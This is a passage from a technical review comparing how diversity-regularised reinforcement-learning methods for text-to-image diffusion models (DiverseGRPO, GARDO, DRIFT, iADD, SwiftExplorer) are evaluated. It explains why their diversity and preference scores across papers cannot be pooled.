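None of these studies asked people whether one set of images was more varied than another. For iADD, 40 raters each saw 30 prompts with four images, one from each method, and chose the best image. They preferred iADD's images to those of DDPO and B²-DiffuRL. That makes 1,200 choices, but the paper reports 4,800 judgements, apparently because it counts every image shown. SwiftExplorer's test had only five raters, who compared images in pairs. Both tests assessed the quality of single images, so a fully collapsed model could still win them.

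### Where the rankings agree

The most consistent result is that adding an explicit diversity step to GRPO makes the images more varied without lowering reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO's DreamSim distance was 19% higher than GRPO's in its own paper and 17% higher in DRIFT's benchmark. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) trained a language model to rewrite prompts, leaving the image generator unchanged, and found a similar advantage over GRPO, averaged over five training seeds.

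The size of the advantage is much less consistent. GARDO's diversity was 60% higher than GRPO's in its own experiment, 18% higher in DRIFT's experiment on the same generator, and 1% higher in TMPO's on FLUX.1-dev. GARDO's diversity even exceeded the pretrained model's in its own experiment, but was 31% below it in DRIFT's. The experiments used different rewards, prompts and diversity measures.

FK steering is a more extreme case. In the SwiftExplorer table it looks almost as varied as the plain generator, but Zhai and colleagues show it returning four nearly identical images. Their four images all come from one search and can descend from the same half-finished image. If the SwiftExplorer test kept one image from each of its separate searches, both results could be right.

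### Why scores from different papers cannot be pooled

Scores with the same name often use different scales. Inception Scores are about 1.3 in the iADD experiments and above 20 in SwiftExplorer's. The pretrained model has a PickScore of 0.17 on DRIFT's scale and would have about 0.86 on DiverseGRPO's, so the 0.91 reported for DRIFT and the 0.88 reported for DiverseGRPO can't be compared directly.

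DreamSim values are also hard to combine. DRIFT uses the squared distance between embeddings, which is twice the cosine distance when the embeddings have length one. If DiverseGRPO uses the cosine distance, doubling its value for Flow-GRPO gives 0.26, still well below the 0.38 that DRIFT reports for GRPO on the same generator. Differences in prompts, training length and sampling settings could contribute to the remaining gap.

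Later papers can also misreport a result. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists DiverseGRPO's gain of 13% to 18% as a gain in Vendi score, but the original table reports it for DreamSim.

Even on a common scale, the choice of reward would matter. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) shows that generators break down in visibly different ways depending on which reward model they over-optimise, so a bonus that prevents one kind of breakdown may not prevent another. A shared benchmark would remove some of these differences. The survey describes DivGenBench, which was built to measure this kind of collapse, but the experiments on DRIFT, DiverseGRPO, iADD and SwiftExplorer did not use it.

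Gains in DreamSim distance were also smaller on newer or larger generators. With PickScore as the reward, DRIFT's average lead fell from 36% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although its lead in recall grew. DiverseGRPO's lead over Flow-GRPO was 19% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14% on FLUX.1-dev, both from 2024.
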